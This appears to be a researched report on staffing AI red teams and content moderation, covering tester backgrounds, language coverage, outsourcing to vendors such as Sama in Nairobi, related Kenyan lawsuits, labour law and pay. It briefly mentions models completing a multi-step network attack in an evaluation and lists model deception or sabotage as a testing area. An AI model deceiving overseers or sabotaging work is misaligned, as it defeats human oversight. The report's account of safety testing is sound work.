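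Most failed at first and improved quickly after their first success. Several drew on experiences that an outsider would be unlikely to think of. One, a private tutor, wrote a scene about how parents in a competitive neighborhood talk about tutors from regional universities. Fourteen of the 20 said the 45-minute session was too short.

The results show that people with no background in AI can become useful testers within an hour. Because the study had no comparison group and participants judged their own successes, it doesn't show that they were better than anyone else. Participants who were more sensitive to bias succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.49, but in a group of 20 the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.77. Participants were also more distressed afterward.

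Security specialists have a different skill, which is knowing how to turn a small weakness into control of a system. The UK institute's staff found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. A crowdworker could not have built that test or recognized each step.

People's backgrounds also affect how they see the job. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use red-teaming data and found that their disciplines influenced whether they treated the work as open exploration or as sorting answers into categories. A team drawn from a single discipline will probably do one of these well and neglect the other.

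The studies don't put the three groups to work on the same model with the same brief, so they can't rank them. A reasonable division of the work would be this:

| Work | Who can do most of it | What to leave to specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Provoking plainly offensive answers | AI attackers and trained generalists | Subtle stereotypes, which members of the group judge best |
| Questions about dangerous science | Generalists, who set aside the refusals | Whether an answer would actually work |
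| Attacks on networks and software | Security specialists | The whole test, apart from repeated runs |
| Deception or sabotage by the model | AI safety researchers | The design of the test and the reading of unclear results |
| Flagged threats and self-harm | Trained reviewers | Borderline cases, with mental health or behavioral experts |

The row on dangerous science shows how to save an expert's time. Suppose a red team asks a model 1,000 questions about laboratory biology, and the model refuses 700 and answers 300. A biologist who needs 15 minutes per response would take 250 hours to read them all. If a generalist sets aside the refusals, the biologist needs 75 hours for the answers and about nine more to check one in 20 of the refusals, which is about a third of the time in total.

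Without the biologist, the team would not know which of the 300 answers mattered. Wrong instructions can look as alarming as correct ones, so developers might spend weeks blocking harmless answers. The team might also miss an answer that looks dull but contains the one detail that makes a procedure work.

A company can find out fairly cheaply which kind of tester it needs. It could give 10 crowdworkers, 10 subject experts and 10 security specialists the same model, brief and number of hours, then ask judges who don't know who produced each result to assess them. Counting the different problems that each group finds and the others miss is more useful than counting successes, because a group with many successes may have found the same weakness 50 times.

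### Languages

In an earlier example, a chatbot company needed 92 reviewers, assuming any of them could read any flag. Keeping one fluent person on duty at all hours for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 120 reviewers, at five people per seat. That would still not cover Arabic, Tamil or Kiswahili.

Social media companies spread their reviewers very unevenly across languages. In the first half of 2025, two-thirds of Meta's reviewers for the EU's official languages worked in Spanish or Portuguese. The other 22 languages had only about 2,600 reviewers in total, an average of about 120 each, and small languages presumably had far fewer.

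The number of people a language needs depends on its share of the flags. In the same example, with 35,000 flags a week at 4 minutes each:

| Share of flags in the language | Flags a week | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,000 | 18 |
| 2% | 700 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 35 | 0.1 |

A company with only two reviewers has nobody working at night and is short-staffed when one of them resigns. Reviewing 35 flags a week in one language takes little more than two hours. For languages with so few flags, a company could share on-call reviewers with other companies through a vendor, or have AI translate the flags and send the doubtful ones to a fluent speaker.

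Current models translate well enough for a reviewer to recognize a plain threat, but they're less reliable where the meaning depends on who is speaking and to whom. The Korean study centered on the word *jibangdae*, which joins the words for "regional area" and "university". Koreans use it to belittle graduates of regional universities, but a reviewer who saw only the literal translation, "regional university", would have no reason to flag it.

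Dialects cause similar trouble within one language. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which language models associated people who wrote in African American English with more negative stereotypes, lower-status jobs and harsher criminal judgments than people who wrote in standard American English. If a model with this bias is used to flag text for review, a reviewer who doesn't know the dialect is poorly placed to correct its mistakes.

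When no reviewer knows the language, the company dismisses real threats and bans people for jokes, and appeals go to staff who can't read the original message either. If the company trains its software on those decisions, the software learns the same mistakes.

Software that recognizes harmful messages poorly in Tamil will raise few Tamil flags, and the company may conclude that it needs few Tamil reviewers. It should instead choose which languages to cover by the number of users and the danger they face, and treat a low flag rate as a reason to check the software. Fluent speakers could write 200 messages that clearly break the rules, in perhaps 10 hours, and compare how many the software flags with how many it flags when the same messages are in English.

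Red teaming has the same gap. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts, and that institutions in richer countries create the vast majority of AI datasets. Translating the prompts helps with harms that are the same everywhere, such as instructions for a weapon, but it can't produce the insults, rumors and scams that exist only in one place, because nobody wrote them in English.

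Covering a specialist subject in several languages is harder still. Few employers will find a virologist who speaks Tamil, but they can pair a virologist with a Tamil speaker. In the earlier example of a release with 12 risk areas in 5 languages, suppose that four areas need an expert and that the experts work only in English. Pairing them with speakers of the other four languages adds a second person to 16 of the 60 combinations of area and language. At 40 hours each, that is 640 extra hours, which raises the team from 31 testers to 40.

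## Choosing who employs the workers, and where

The hypothetical chatbot company could hire its 92 reviewers itself or pay an outsourcing vendor in Nairobi or Manila to employ them. For its 31 red teamers, it could also use a contract marketplace or offer prizes to anyone who breaks the model. The choice determines who trains the workers, hears their complaints and can dismiss them, though price usually gets the most attention. It also affects which company has to answer in court if the work harms them.

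### Four arrangements compared

| | Own staff | Contract marketplace | Outsourcing vendor abroad | Prize competition or bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest for steady work, and continues when there is little to do | High hourly rates for experts, but only while a project lasts | Lowest hourly cost for general reviewing | Prizes for accepted findings, plus staff to judge entries |
| Speed | Months to hire | Days or weeks | Slow to set up, then quick to expand | Quick to open, but nobody knows who will enter |
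| Secrecy | Strongest | Weaker, since contractors may also work for rivals | Depends on the vendor's controls | Weakest, so it suits released models |
| Continuity | Best | Poor | Good until the contract ends | Almost none |
| Expertise | The product and its rules | The widest choice of subjects | Languages and consistent use of the rules | Attacks that staff would not think of |
| Who answers for harm to workers | The company | Often the workers themselves | The vendor, and perhaps the client | Usually the participants themselves |

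These ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement. A company's own employees suit work that needs authority or inside access, such as deciding on escalated threats, changing the rules or testing a model that is still secret, but they are an expensive way to cover a three-week rush before a launch.

A contract marketplace suits short jobs for subject experts. The biologist who checks the red team's 300 laboratory answers has about 84 hours of work, and the company owes nothing further once it ends. But contractors may have several clients at once. An official of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, quoted in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), had heard of people doing three jobs at the same time. A company can't learn from a confidentiality agreement whether the person testing its model also tests a competitor's.

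Self-employed contractors also bear costs that an employer would otherwise pay. WageIndicator, which collects data on pay and working conditions, surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers with the association. Women reported an average of 20 unpaid hours a month, and 28% of the men spent time on unpaid administration, training or contact with possible clients.

In a bounty, the company publishes a target and rules, then pays for each new weakness it accepts. Suppose it pays $5,000 each for 20 findings. The payouts total $100,000 whether 50 or 500 people take part, and the company also pays staff to read every entry. If 500 people spend 10 hours each, the company gets 5,000 hours of work for an average payout of $20 an hour, though at least 480 of them earn nothing.

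Participants choose what to attack, so a bounty may produce 15 versions of one weakness and no tests of stalking requests in Portuguese. Bounties work best as a supplement to planned testing. Companies can't use them to staff monitoring, because they can't show users' private conversations to whoever signs up.

For large volumes of routine reviewing, the practical choice is usually between the company's own staff and a vendor. Sama, one such vendor, set its lowest salary in Nairobi at about $238 a month in 2025. At that salary, 92 reviewers would together earn about $22,000 a month, less than four American reviewers would earn on salaries of $70,000 a year. The vendor charges its client more than it pays in wages, but the wage gap explains why so much of this work has moved abroad.

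### Meta and Sama in Nairobi

Content moderation has the longest record of companies hiring reviewers through vendors abroad, and Meta's contract with Sama is among the best documented. Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco and its largest office in Nairobi. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a hub that did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. One moderator there, a former university teacher from Ethiopia, had 60 to 70 seconds to decide on each post. His colleagues came from several African countries, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*.

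In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta over working conditions. He accused them of forced labor, partly because the job advertisements didn't warn applicants what the work involved. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that follows such cases.

Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. According to Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Meta's lawyer argued that Sama was a Kenyan employer and accepted full responsibility as such, while Meta was a foreign company with no real or virtual presence in Kenya. Motaung's lawyer answered that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users and paid the country's digital service tax.

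Sama announced in January 2023 that it would eliminate its moderation jobs, and left the business on March 31. Meta gave the work to Majorel, an outsourcing company based in Luxembourg. That March, 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, and the group later grew to about 185. They called the redundancies a sham and a punishment for Motaung's case. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Majorel said it set its own hiring criteria, had already recruited across eastern and southern Africa and had begun training its new staff.

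In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya sided with the moderators for the time being. His orders, which Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) sets out in full, went a long way:

- Meta and Sama could not dismiss the moderators or worsen their terms until the court had decided the case, and expiring contracts had to continue.
- Meta could not use Majorel or anyone else to replace them in eastern and southern Africa.
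- Meta and Majorel could not reject qualified applicants for having worked through Sama.
- Meta and Sama had to provide medical and psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling".

The judge also treated Meta as the main employer and Sama as its agent. Sama then stopped paying the moderators, and the court ordered Sama to pay the missing wages, according to CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages*. Mediation collapsed in October 2023, and the moderators' lawyers accused Meta of scuttling it.

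On September 20, 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya (Reuters, *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor*, 2024). In a separate decision that day, it set aside Judge Ongaya's orders, finding that he had settled final questions at a preliminary stage. This sent the question of whether Meta was an employer back to the trial court.

Sama had continued to label AI training data for Meta, some of it from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In early 2026 two Swedish newspapers, working with Kenyan journalists, found that contracted workers in Nairobi routinely reviewed footage that users had recorded. According to Booth (2026), the footage showed some wearers using the toilet or having sex. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* says the newspapers' reports led to an inquiry by the UK's data protection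 regulator, a Kenyan privacy investigation and a class action in the United States.

Meta then ended the contract. On April 16, 2026, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people, roughly a third of its staff in Kenya. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that Sama had tried and failed to persuade Meta to continue the work. The Oversight Lab, an African group that campaigns on technology policy and advised the workers, said they got six days' notice. A workers' organization alleged that Meta's real reason for ending the contract was that workers had spoken out. The timing fits that claim but doesn't prove it, and Meta hadn't directly addressed the accusation.

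The dispute remains unsettled more than four years after Motaung sued. Ngugi's (2026) *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* still described the legal fight in November as a test of whether Meta can distance itself from people it never formally employed. Thirty former moderators have also filed a claim for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

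A fourth case concerns Facebook users. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports on a petition in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal institute say Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. In 2021, gunmen shot and killed one petitioner's father, a chemistry professor, after a viral post attacked him.

| Case | Who is suing | Latest position |
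|---|---|---|
| Working conditions (May 2022) | Daniel Motaung, for himself and other moderators | Case against Meta may go ahead in Kenya |
| Dismissals and alleged blacklisting (March 2023) | About 185 moderators | Same, but without the June 2023 orders |
| Hate speech in Ethiopia (December 2022) | Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute | High Court accepted the case and scheduled a hearing on new evidence for November 12, 2026 |
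| Trauma and exploitation (undated) | 30 former moderators | Claim filed |

Nobody can yet say how much these cases might cost. Hellerstein put the 185 moderators' claim at $1.6 billion, or nearly $9 million each. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that they wanted damages of one million shillings each, or about $7,700, though that figure may cover only one part of the claim. The courts could also award a different amount, or nothing.

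### What Meta gained and lost

Outsourcing let Meta end the labeling contract in 2026 without dismissing any workers itself. Sama had also handled the redundancies when it stopped doing moderation in 2023. Kenyan law requires an employer that declares redundancies to give at least a month's notice or pay, plus 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. If all 1,108 people earned Sama's lowest salary and had worked there for two years, the total would be only about $530,000, and Sama would bear that cost unless the contract provided otherwise.

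Meta has also gone more than four years without a final ruling on whether it employed the moderators. Such a delay has some benefit for a company, though it also means years of legal fees and bad publicity.

Hiring through Sama didn't keep Meta out of Kenya's courts. In the Ethiopian case, which was about Meta's own algorithms, the High Court based its jurisdiction on the Nairobi center where Sama moderated content for Meta. The center was operating when the petitioners filed.

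The change of vendors went badly too. Majorel had already leased offices and trained staff when the judge stopped it from taking over. Its lawyer later told the Court of Appeal that Majorel had been unable to do the moderation work and was under severe financial pressure. The court lifted the orders only after more than 15 months. It isn't clear how Meta covered the region in the meantime, but a client with a small team of its own could have sent it the urgent cases.

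Meta also lost control over sensitive information. The smart-glasses reports came from outsourced workers and led to inquiries in three countries. Outsourcing doesn't by itself cause leaks, since employees also talk to journalists, but it gave Meta less say over who saw the footage and what those people thought of their employer. The contract price is secret, so outsiders can't compare these losses with what Meta saved.

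### When a contract ends, trained people scatter

Some of the laid-off workers presumably stayed in similar jobs serving Sama's other clients, but many had no such prospect. WageIndicator reported that people planned to move to other platforms, return to their home countries or leave Nairobi because they couldn't support themselves. Edwin Mwaura, a labeler with eight years of experience who kept his job, said that ordinary companies don't recognize the value of his skills. If so, workers who leave the industry are unlikely to find jobs that use their skills, and the next AI company to open in Nairobi will have to train new people.

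The client pays for this as well. Suppose the chatbot company replaces its vendor, and new reviewers take three months to reach full competence, doing half the normal work on average until then. Each new reviewer costs the company six weeks of lost work:

| What happens to the 92 reviewers | New people to train | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| All leave | 92 | 138 reviewer-months |
| The new vendor hires 60 of them | 32 | 48 reviewer-months |
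| The company uses two equal vendors and replaces one | 46 | 69 reviewer-months |

The loss in the first row equals more than 11 years of one person's work, and flags keep arriving at the usual rate while it happens. A company can reduce this loss by requiring, in both vendors' contracts, that the new vendor offer jobs to the old vendor's reviewers. The June 2023 order was weaker because it only barred Meta and Majorel from excluding the old vendor's reviewers.

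Splitting the work between two vendors makes a sudden exit by one of them less dangerous, but each then needs its own managers, trainers and night cover. With only 92 reviewers, a better safeguard may be for the company to keep the written rules, training material and archive of decided cases in-house. The company should also ask how much of the vendor's business it represents. If a third of the vendor's staff work for one client, losing that client can put them out of work, so the vendor has good reason to withhold bad news from it.

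### The chain beyond Kenya

Content moderation and data labeling in Africa extend far beyond Nairobi. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) worked with the African Content Moderators Union to find out which companies do this work and where. They identified 17 firms connected to it, ten of which had active operations in Africa, in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. An earlier version of the map, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarized, covered 39 countries.

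Only six of the 17 firms have their headquarters in Africa. Five are based in North America, four in Europe, one in the Middle East and one in Southeast Asia, and their clients are mostly North American and European. Some, such as Toloka AI, hire Africans to work remotely and have no office there. Others describe themselves as call centers and may give moderators contracts as "customer service representatives", so a client can't rely on job titles to find out who reads its users' messages.

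The researchers also surveyed 81 workers. Of the 63 who answered the question about contract length, 15 had a contract for less than three months, five had one for three to six months, and seven had no contract. The union sent out the questionnaire through its contacts. Almost everyone who gave a location was in Kenya, and 67 of the 81 were out of work. These figures can show what some workers went through, but they aren't rates for workers across the continent or for today's staff.

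Chinese AI firms recruit students in Kenya through Google Forms, organize them in WhatsApp groups and pay them by phone through middlemen, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, which summarizes an investigation by the news site Rest of World. The workers have no formal contracts and often don't know which company they are working for. Each has to classify up to 26,000 video clips a day, which leaves as little as 1.7 seconds per clip in a 12-hour shift without breaks.

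A client that buys this kind of work can't find out who the workers were or ask them how they reached a decision. At that speed, the labels probably contain many errors. The method may be good enough for sorting huge amounts of video, where individual mistakes matter little, but a threat of violence needs a reviewer who has time to read it and whom the company can contact again.

The Philippines and India are the two largest outsourcing countries. Their outsourcing companies employ millions of people, mostly in call centers and office services, and automation has started to take over some of their tasks, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026). Automation may make it easier to find reviewers, because many people with experience of customers, computers and night shifts will be looking for other work. Vendors may also have little reason to invest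 in long training for jobs they expect to disappear.

In 2023 an estimated 100,000 people worldwide worked for contractors that moderated content. Majorel alone had over 22,000 employees in Africa, though not all were moderators. A company that needs 92 reviewers would add about 0.4% to a workforce of that size, so it will probably get the vendor's standard terms unless it pays for better ones. A smaller vendor may offer more attention, but using one would bring the dependence described above.

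### The industry's case

Vendors and the governments that court them can fairly argue that the jobs are real and many people want them. Kenya's president, William Ruto, has promised a million jobs in outsourcing and other services delivered by computer. Estimates of youth unemployment in Kenya differ widely. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers on working conditions, cites a World Bank estimate of 11.9%, while The Decoder gives 67%. The two must define unemployment differently, and the lower figure leaves out many young people who scrape by on casual work.

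Wages compare better with local alternatives than with American pay. Fairwork confirmed that Sama paid above the legal minimum, reliably and on time, and provided private health insurance to workers on fixed-term contracts. The students who label videos for Chinese firms earn as little as 700 shillings a shift, which over 22 shifts a month would come to about half of Sama's lowest salary. An activist campaign that drove out the companies under scrutiny could leave workers with employers like the Chinese firms.

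Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, argued that much higher pay would "distort local labor markets". This is a weaker defense because, although paying moderators more might draw teachers or nurses away from their professions, a few thousand jobs can't have much effect on wages in a country as large as Kenya. Fairwork also found that Sama's living wage calculation left out the cost of feeding workers' dependents.

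Offshore offices can also cover the hours when an American company's staff are asleep. Nairobi is eight hours ahead of New York in winter, so a shift from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. there runs from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. in New York. More of the staff can then work by day, though one seat around the clock still takes about five people. Tired reviewers make more mistakes, and people who can sleep at night are more likely to stay. A vendor in Nairobi can also recruit speakers of languages that are hard to find in California.

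All of this supports sending work to Kenya, but it doesn't justify such short contracts or only six days' notice of job losses. A client can pay for year-long contracts, severance and health cover in Nairobi and still spend much less than it would at home.

A company that hires a vendor also has to check that it gets what it pays for. Sama, for example, calls itself a "responsible AI" company and invited Fairwork's first assessment in 2023. Fairwork gave it no points out of ten. After Sama made 24 changes or commitments, the score rose to five. In 2025 Fairwork couldn't confirm that seven of the 24 had happened, and the score fell to three. Fairwork withheld points where it lacked evidence, so a missing point doesn't prove a violation.

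For the second assessment, Sama didn't let the researchers visit its sites in Kenya and Uganda or survey the whole workforce. They interviewed 32 workers they found through unions, scholars and social media. A client has more power than a university to insist on access, at least before it signs a contract.

### How warnings get lost between reviewer and client

Reviewers are often the first to notice a new kind of abuse, and the people who write the rules need to hear about it. In a company's own office, a reviewer tells a manager, who tells the policy team. With a vendor, the message may go from the reviewer to a team leader, an operations manager, an account manager, the client's vendor manager and finally the policy team. If each person passes on 70% of warnings, 49% reach the policy team from an in-house reviewer and 17% from a vendor's reviewer.

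The 70% figure is invented, but people along the longer route do have reasons to keep quiet. An account manager who reports that the reviewers can't keep up may lose the contract. A reviewer whose own contract ends in two months depends on the team leader's good opinion.

There is decent evidence that workers are afraid to speak up. Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues about problems at work, 52 named fear of reprisal for speaking up and 42 named strict confidentiality agreements. Fairwork's interviewees said they could lose their next contract if they complained. Sama doesn't employ anyone permanently, and between contracts workers are "benched", waiting without pay in the hope of being rehired. One worker said that staff had tried to speak up but were "afraid of losing our jobs".

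Confidentiality agreements also keep workers from taking problems to anyone outside their employer. The moderators who sued in 2023 asked the court to declare theirs invalid. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that the Data Labelers Association is also campaigning against these agreements. A company needs to keep its users' data and its detection methods secret, but an agreement that leaves a worker unsure whether it is safe to talk to the client, a doctor or a regulator protects the vendor more than the users.

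The smart-glasses case fits this pattern. People who had seen private footage described it to journalists, and their employer's largest known client then left. It isn't known whether any of them had first told Sama or Meta. Workers elsewhere will have noticed that the client left after the footage was described to journalists, whatever its reason for leaving.

Most of the evidence concerns complaints about pay, hours and treatment, and a moderator who is afraid to mention overtime may still report a new scam without hesitation. Nobody has measured how many warnings about content fail to reach a client, or compared vendors' staff with employees on this point. Still, a culture of fear probably discourages some of these warnings too.

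A shorter route isn't enough either, because someone at the client can still decide not to act on a warning, as happened at Meta and OpenAI. Meta had a program through which local organizations in Ethiopia could report dangerous posts, and members said the company was complacent about their reports. At OpenAI, employees took the Tumbler Ridge user seriously, but management decided against calling the police.

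The chatbot company could inexpensively help reviewers' warnings reach it by letting them write directly to its policy staff, without copying the vendor. If each of the 92 reviewers sent one note a week and each note took 10 minutes to read, reading them would take about 15 hours, or half of one person's productive week. The contract should state that confidentiality doesn't prevent reviewers from sending these notes, seeking medical care or speaking to the authorities, and it should forbid the vendor to consider the notes when deciding whose contracts to renew. Sama promised Fairwork a similar safeguard for grievances in 2025, but it was too early to tell whether it worked.

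The company can also test the longer route by asking five reviewers to raise an agreed question with their team leaders, then recording how many of the questions reach the policy team, how long they take and whether their meaning has changed.

Workers' associations offer another channel. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed the African Content Moderators Union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Data Labelers Association had 1,100 members by June 2026. Its officials say the attention it has attracted led CloudFactory, a vendor, to offer contracts of three and six months on new projects. They count these short contracts as progress, which suggests that terms elsewhere in the industry are often worse.

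Neither organization bargains with Sama. Fairwork found that Sama had adopted a policy on the right to join a union but hadn't recognized any independent body of workers. A client could ask its vendors to recognize one, or meet the associations itself. Some would see that as a risk, since a court might later treat it as evidence that the client was an employer.

### The law in Kenya, the EU and the ILO

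Kenya's courts have established that workers can sue a foreign client there, but they haven't decided when the client is liable. Judge Ongaya's view that Meta was the main employer no longer has any force, and the trial court will have to reconsider the question with full evidence. Control over the work is likely to matter a great deal. A client that wants good reviewing has to write the rules, choose the software and measure accuracy, and a claimant would use those facts to show that the client acted as an employer. It is safer to assume some liability and budget for it.

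Parliament could change this by passing the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, which could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labor and human rights violations. The bill was still before Parliament when Fairwork published its report in December 2025. The dispute over Sama helped bring it about. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal troubles to the president. According to 35 tech workers who are challenging the bill in court, he publicly promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect the company from lawsuits. The workers also object to the lack of public hearings in the Senate, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A company signing a long contract in Kenya can't count on the bill to protect it.

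Kenya's rules on redundancy have become stricter for employers. In June 2026 the employment court ruled that an employer must prove that a job has truly become unnecessary, and that restructuring alone isn't enough (Techweez, 2026, *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant*). The court ordered a Nokia subsidiary to pay one former employee 9.8 million shillings, about $76,000 (Ndege, 2026, *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs*).

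A vendor whose client has stopped buying a service can probably meet that test. Meeting it is harder when the client has only moved the same work to another vendor nearby, as the moderators say happened in 2023. Many data workers don't get as far as a redundancy claim, because their contracts expire. Sama pays no severance when it doesn't renew a fixed-term contract.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is more relevant to contract marketplaces. It covers platforms that use automated systems to organize work done inside the EU, wherever the platform is based. If a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that it employs the worker unless it proves otherwise. Platforms can't leave the decision to close a worker's account to software alone. They must also give workers a private way to contact one another, which is unusual in this industry.

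EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Some usually miss such deadlines, and each country decides the details of the presumption, so a company has to check the rules wherever its contractors live. An AI company that finds red teamers in Spain through a marketplace should ask who would owe back pay and social security contributions if a court declared them employees. The directive doesn't cover moderators who work outside the EU, such as those in Nairobi.

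The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, covers more countries but has less power over them. In June 2025 its members decided to prepare a binding convention and a nonbinding recommendation on platform work, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so a data worker in Nairobi could rely on this one only if Kenya ratified it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one can't bind any government before the middle of 2027.

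## Setting pay

People who test AI systems, review what users do with them or label the data behind them earn from about $1 to more than $200 an hour. A company has to decide where in that range its jobs belong and work out what it gets for paying more.

### What the work pays

The best-documented low wages come from Nairobi, where the vendor Sama labeled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for OpenAI from November 2021 to March 2022. OpenAI used the labeled text to build a filter for ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on payslips and contracts to report what the workers were paid. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior labelers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and the senior labelers who checked their work took home up to $2. Junior labelers earned 21,000 shillings a month (about $170), plus about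 $70 because the material was explicit and a commission for meeting targets.

Sama gave a higher pay range, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and said the $12.50 client price also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* gives the same client price and puts pay at $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax.

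The hypothetical chatbot company would pay about $2.4 million a year for 92 reviewers working 2,080 hours each at $12.50 an hour. The reviewers would take home about $250,000 of that, at $1.32 an hour. Doubling their take-home pay would raise the company's bill by only about 11%, plus tax. The vendor might keep the increase, so the contract should state the wage and let the company inspect payslips.

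Pay in Kenya was still low in 2026. Among the 57 data workers WageIndicator surveyed, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170) a month from their main platform or vendor, and men earned 26,107 shillings (about $200). A few men who worked very long hours raised the male average. Most respondents earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women reached WageIndicator's "living tariff", the amount a self-employed worker needs to live on after paying for things like electricity and internet access. These figures are rough because the respondents were volunteers who answered during a wave of layoffs.

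American data workers earn more per hour, though many don't get enough hours. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, reports a 2025 survey of 160 of them that the union ran with the advocacy group TechEquity. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. At the median wage, someone who waits eight unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones earns less than $12 an hour.

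Red teaming through a contract marketplace pays several times as much. Mercor's *AI Red Team* (2025) advertised $54 to $111 an hour for novices in the United States, Britain or Canada. Its *AI Safety Red Teamer*, a 2026 posting for Europe, offered $70 to $84 an hour but required at least five years of relevant experience. At the European rates, the 2,400 hours of testing in the earlier release example would cost $168,000 to $202,000 before the marketplace's fee.

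High hourly rates don't guarantee a high income. Mercor claims to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026). That is about 23,000 paid hours a day, or less than one hour for each of the 30,000 contractors the company hired in 2025. If they shared the pay equally, each would get about $24,000 a year, close to what the American data workers earned. Many of the 30,000 had presumably already finished their projects, so those still working would have earned more.

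Salaried security analysts earned a median of $124,910 in the United States in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000 across its five levels in an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

The nonprofit evaluator METR pays the most of the employers here. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article, reported salaries of up to $503,000. METR's own posting for technical staff lists a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116, with more possible for exceptional researchers. Its advertisement for an application security engineer lists $328,000 to $579,000.

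The table puts these figures on an hourly basis. It assumes 2,080 hours a year for salaried staff, a 45-hour week for the Kenyan survey and $1.33 to the pound:

| Worker | Place and date | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Data workers in the WageIndicator survey | Kenya, 2026 | about 0.90 to 1 |
| Sama labelers on the OpenAI project | Nairobi, 2021–22 | 1.32 to 2, after tax |
| Data workers | United States, 2025 | 15 (median) |
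| Security analysts | United States, 2024 | 60 (median) |
| Red-team contractors, novice | US, UK and Canada, 2025 | 54 to 111 |
| Red-team contractors, experienced | Europe, 2026 | 70 to 84 |
| AI Security Institute staff | UK, 2026 | 42 to 93 |
| METR technical staff | Berkeley, 2026 | 137 to 242 |

The contractors' rates also have to cover their insurance and holidays. AI companies don't publish what they pay the people who read flagged conversations. The Kenyan and American data workers are probably the closest match for outsourced reviewers.

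### A Kenyan wage in local prices

A dollar buys more in Nairobi than in San Francisco. Economists adjust for this with a purchasing-power factor, the number of units of local currency that buy what one dollar buys in the United States. *Kenya Average PPP Conversion Factor 1990-2025* puts Kenya's factor at 42.26 shillings for 2022. At the exchange rate Perrigo used, a dollar was worth about 124 shillings, nearly three times as many.

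The junior labeler's $1.32 was about 163 shillings. Dividing by 42.26 to adjust for lower local prices gives $3.86, so an hour's pay bought roughly what $3.86 would buy in the United States. The same calculation turns the senior labelers' $2 into about $5.85. Even after this adjustment, the junior labeler's hourly pay was only about a quarter of the median American data worker's.

The factor covers the whole economy, including government spending and investment. Our World in Data (2026) publishes a version for household spending, which would suit wages better and might change the result somewhat. Neither version is a good guide to the price of a laptop or phone, which costs about as much in Nairobi as elsewhere.

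Sama has made a far more generous comparison, saying that the 26,600 to 40,000 shillings a month it paid was comparable to an American wage of $30 to $45 an hour, according to BigDATAwire. In purchasing power, those salaries equal $630 to $950 a month, or roughly $3 to $5 an hour. Sama may have meant that its workers ranked as high among Kenyan earners as someone on $30 an hour does among Americans. That could be true, but it doesn't mean that they could buy as much.

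### Why pay differs so much

Pay at the top of the range is high largely because the skills are scarce. The AI Security Institute competes with AI companies for the same few experts by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half of the total. That total, about $193,000, is still well below METR's minimum. The institute also offers non-financial benefits that specialists can't get elsewhere, such as access to models before release and direct influence on government.

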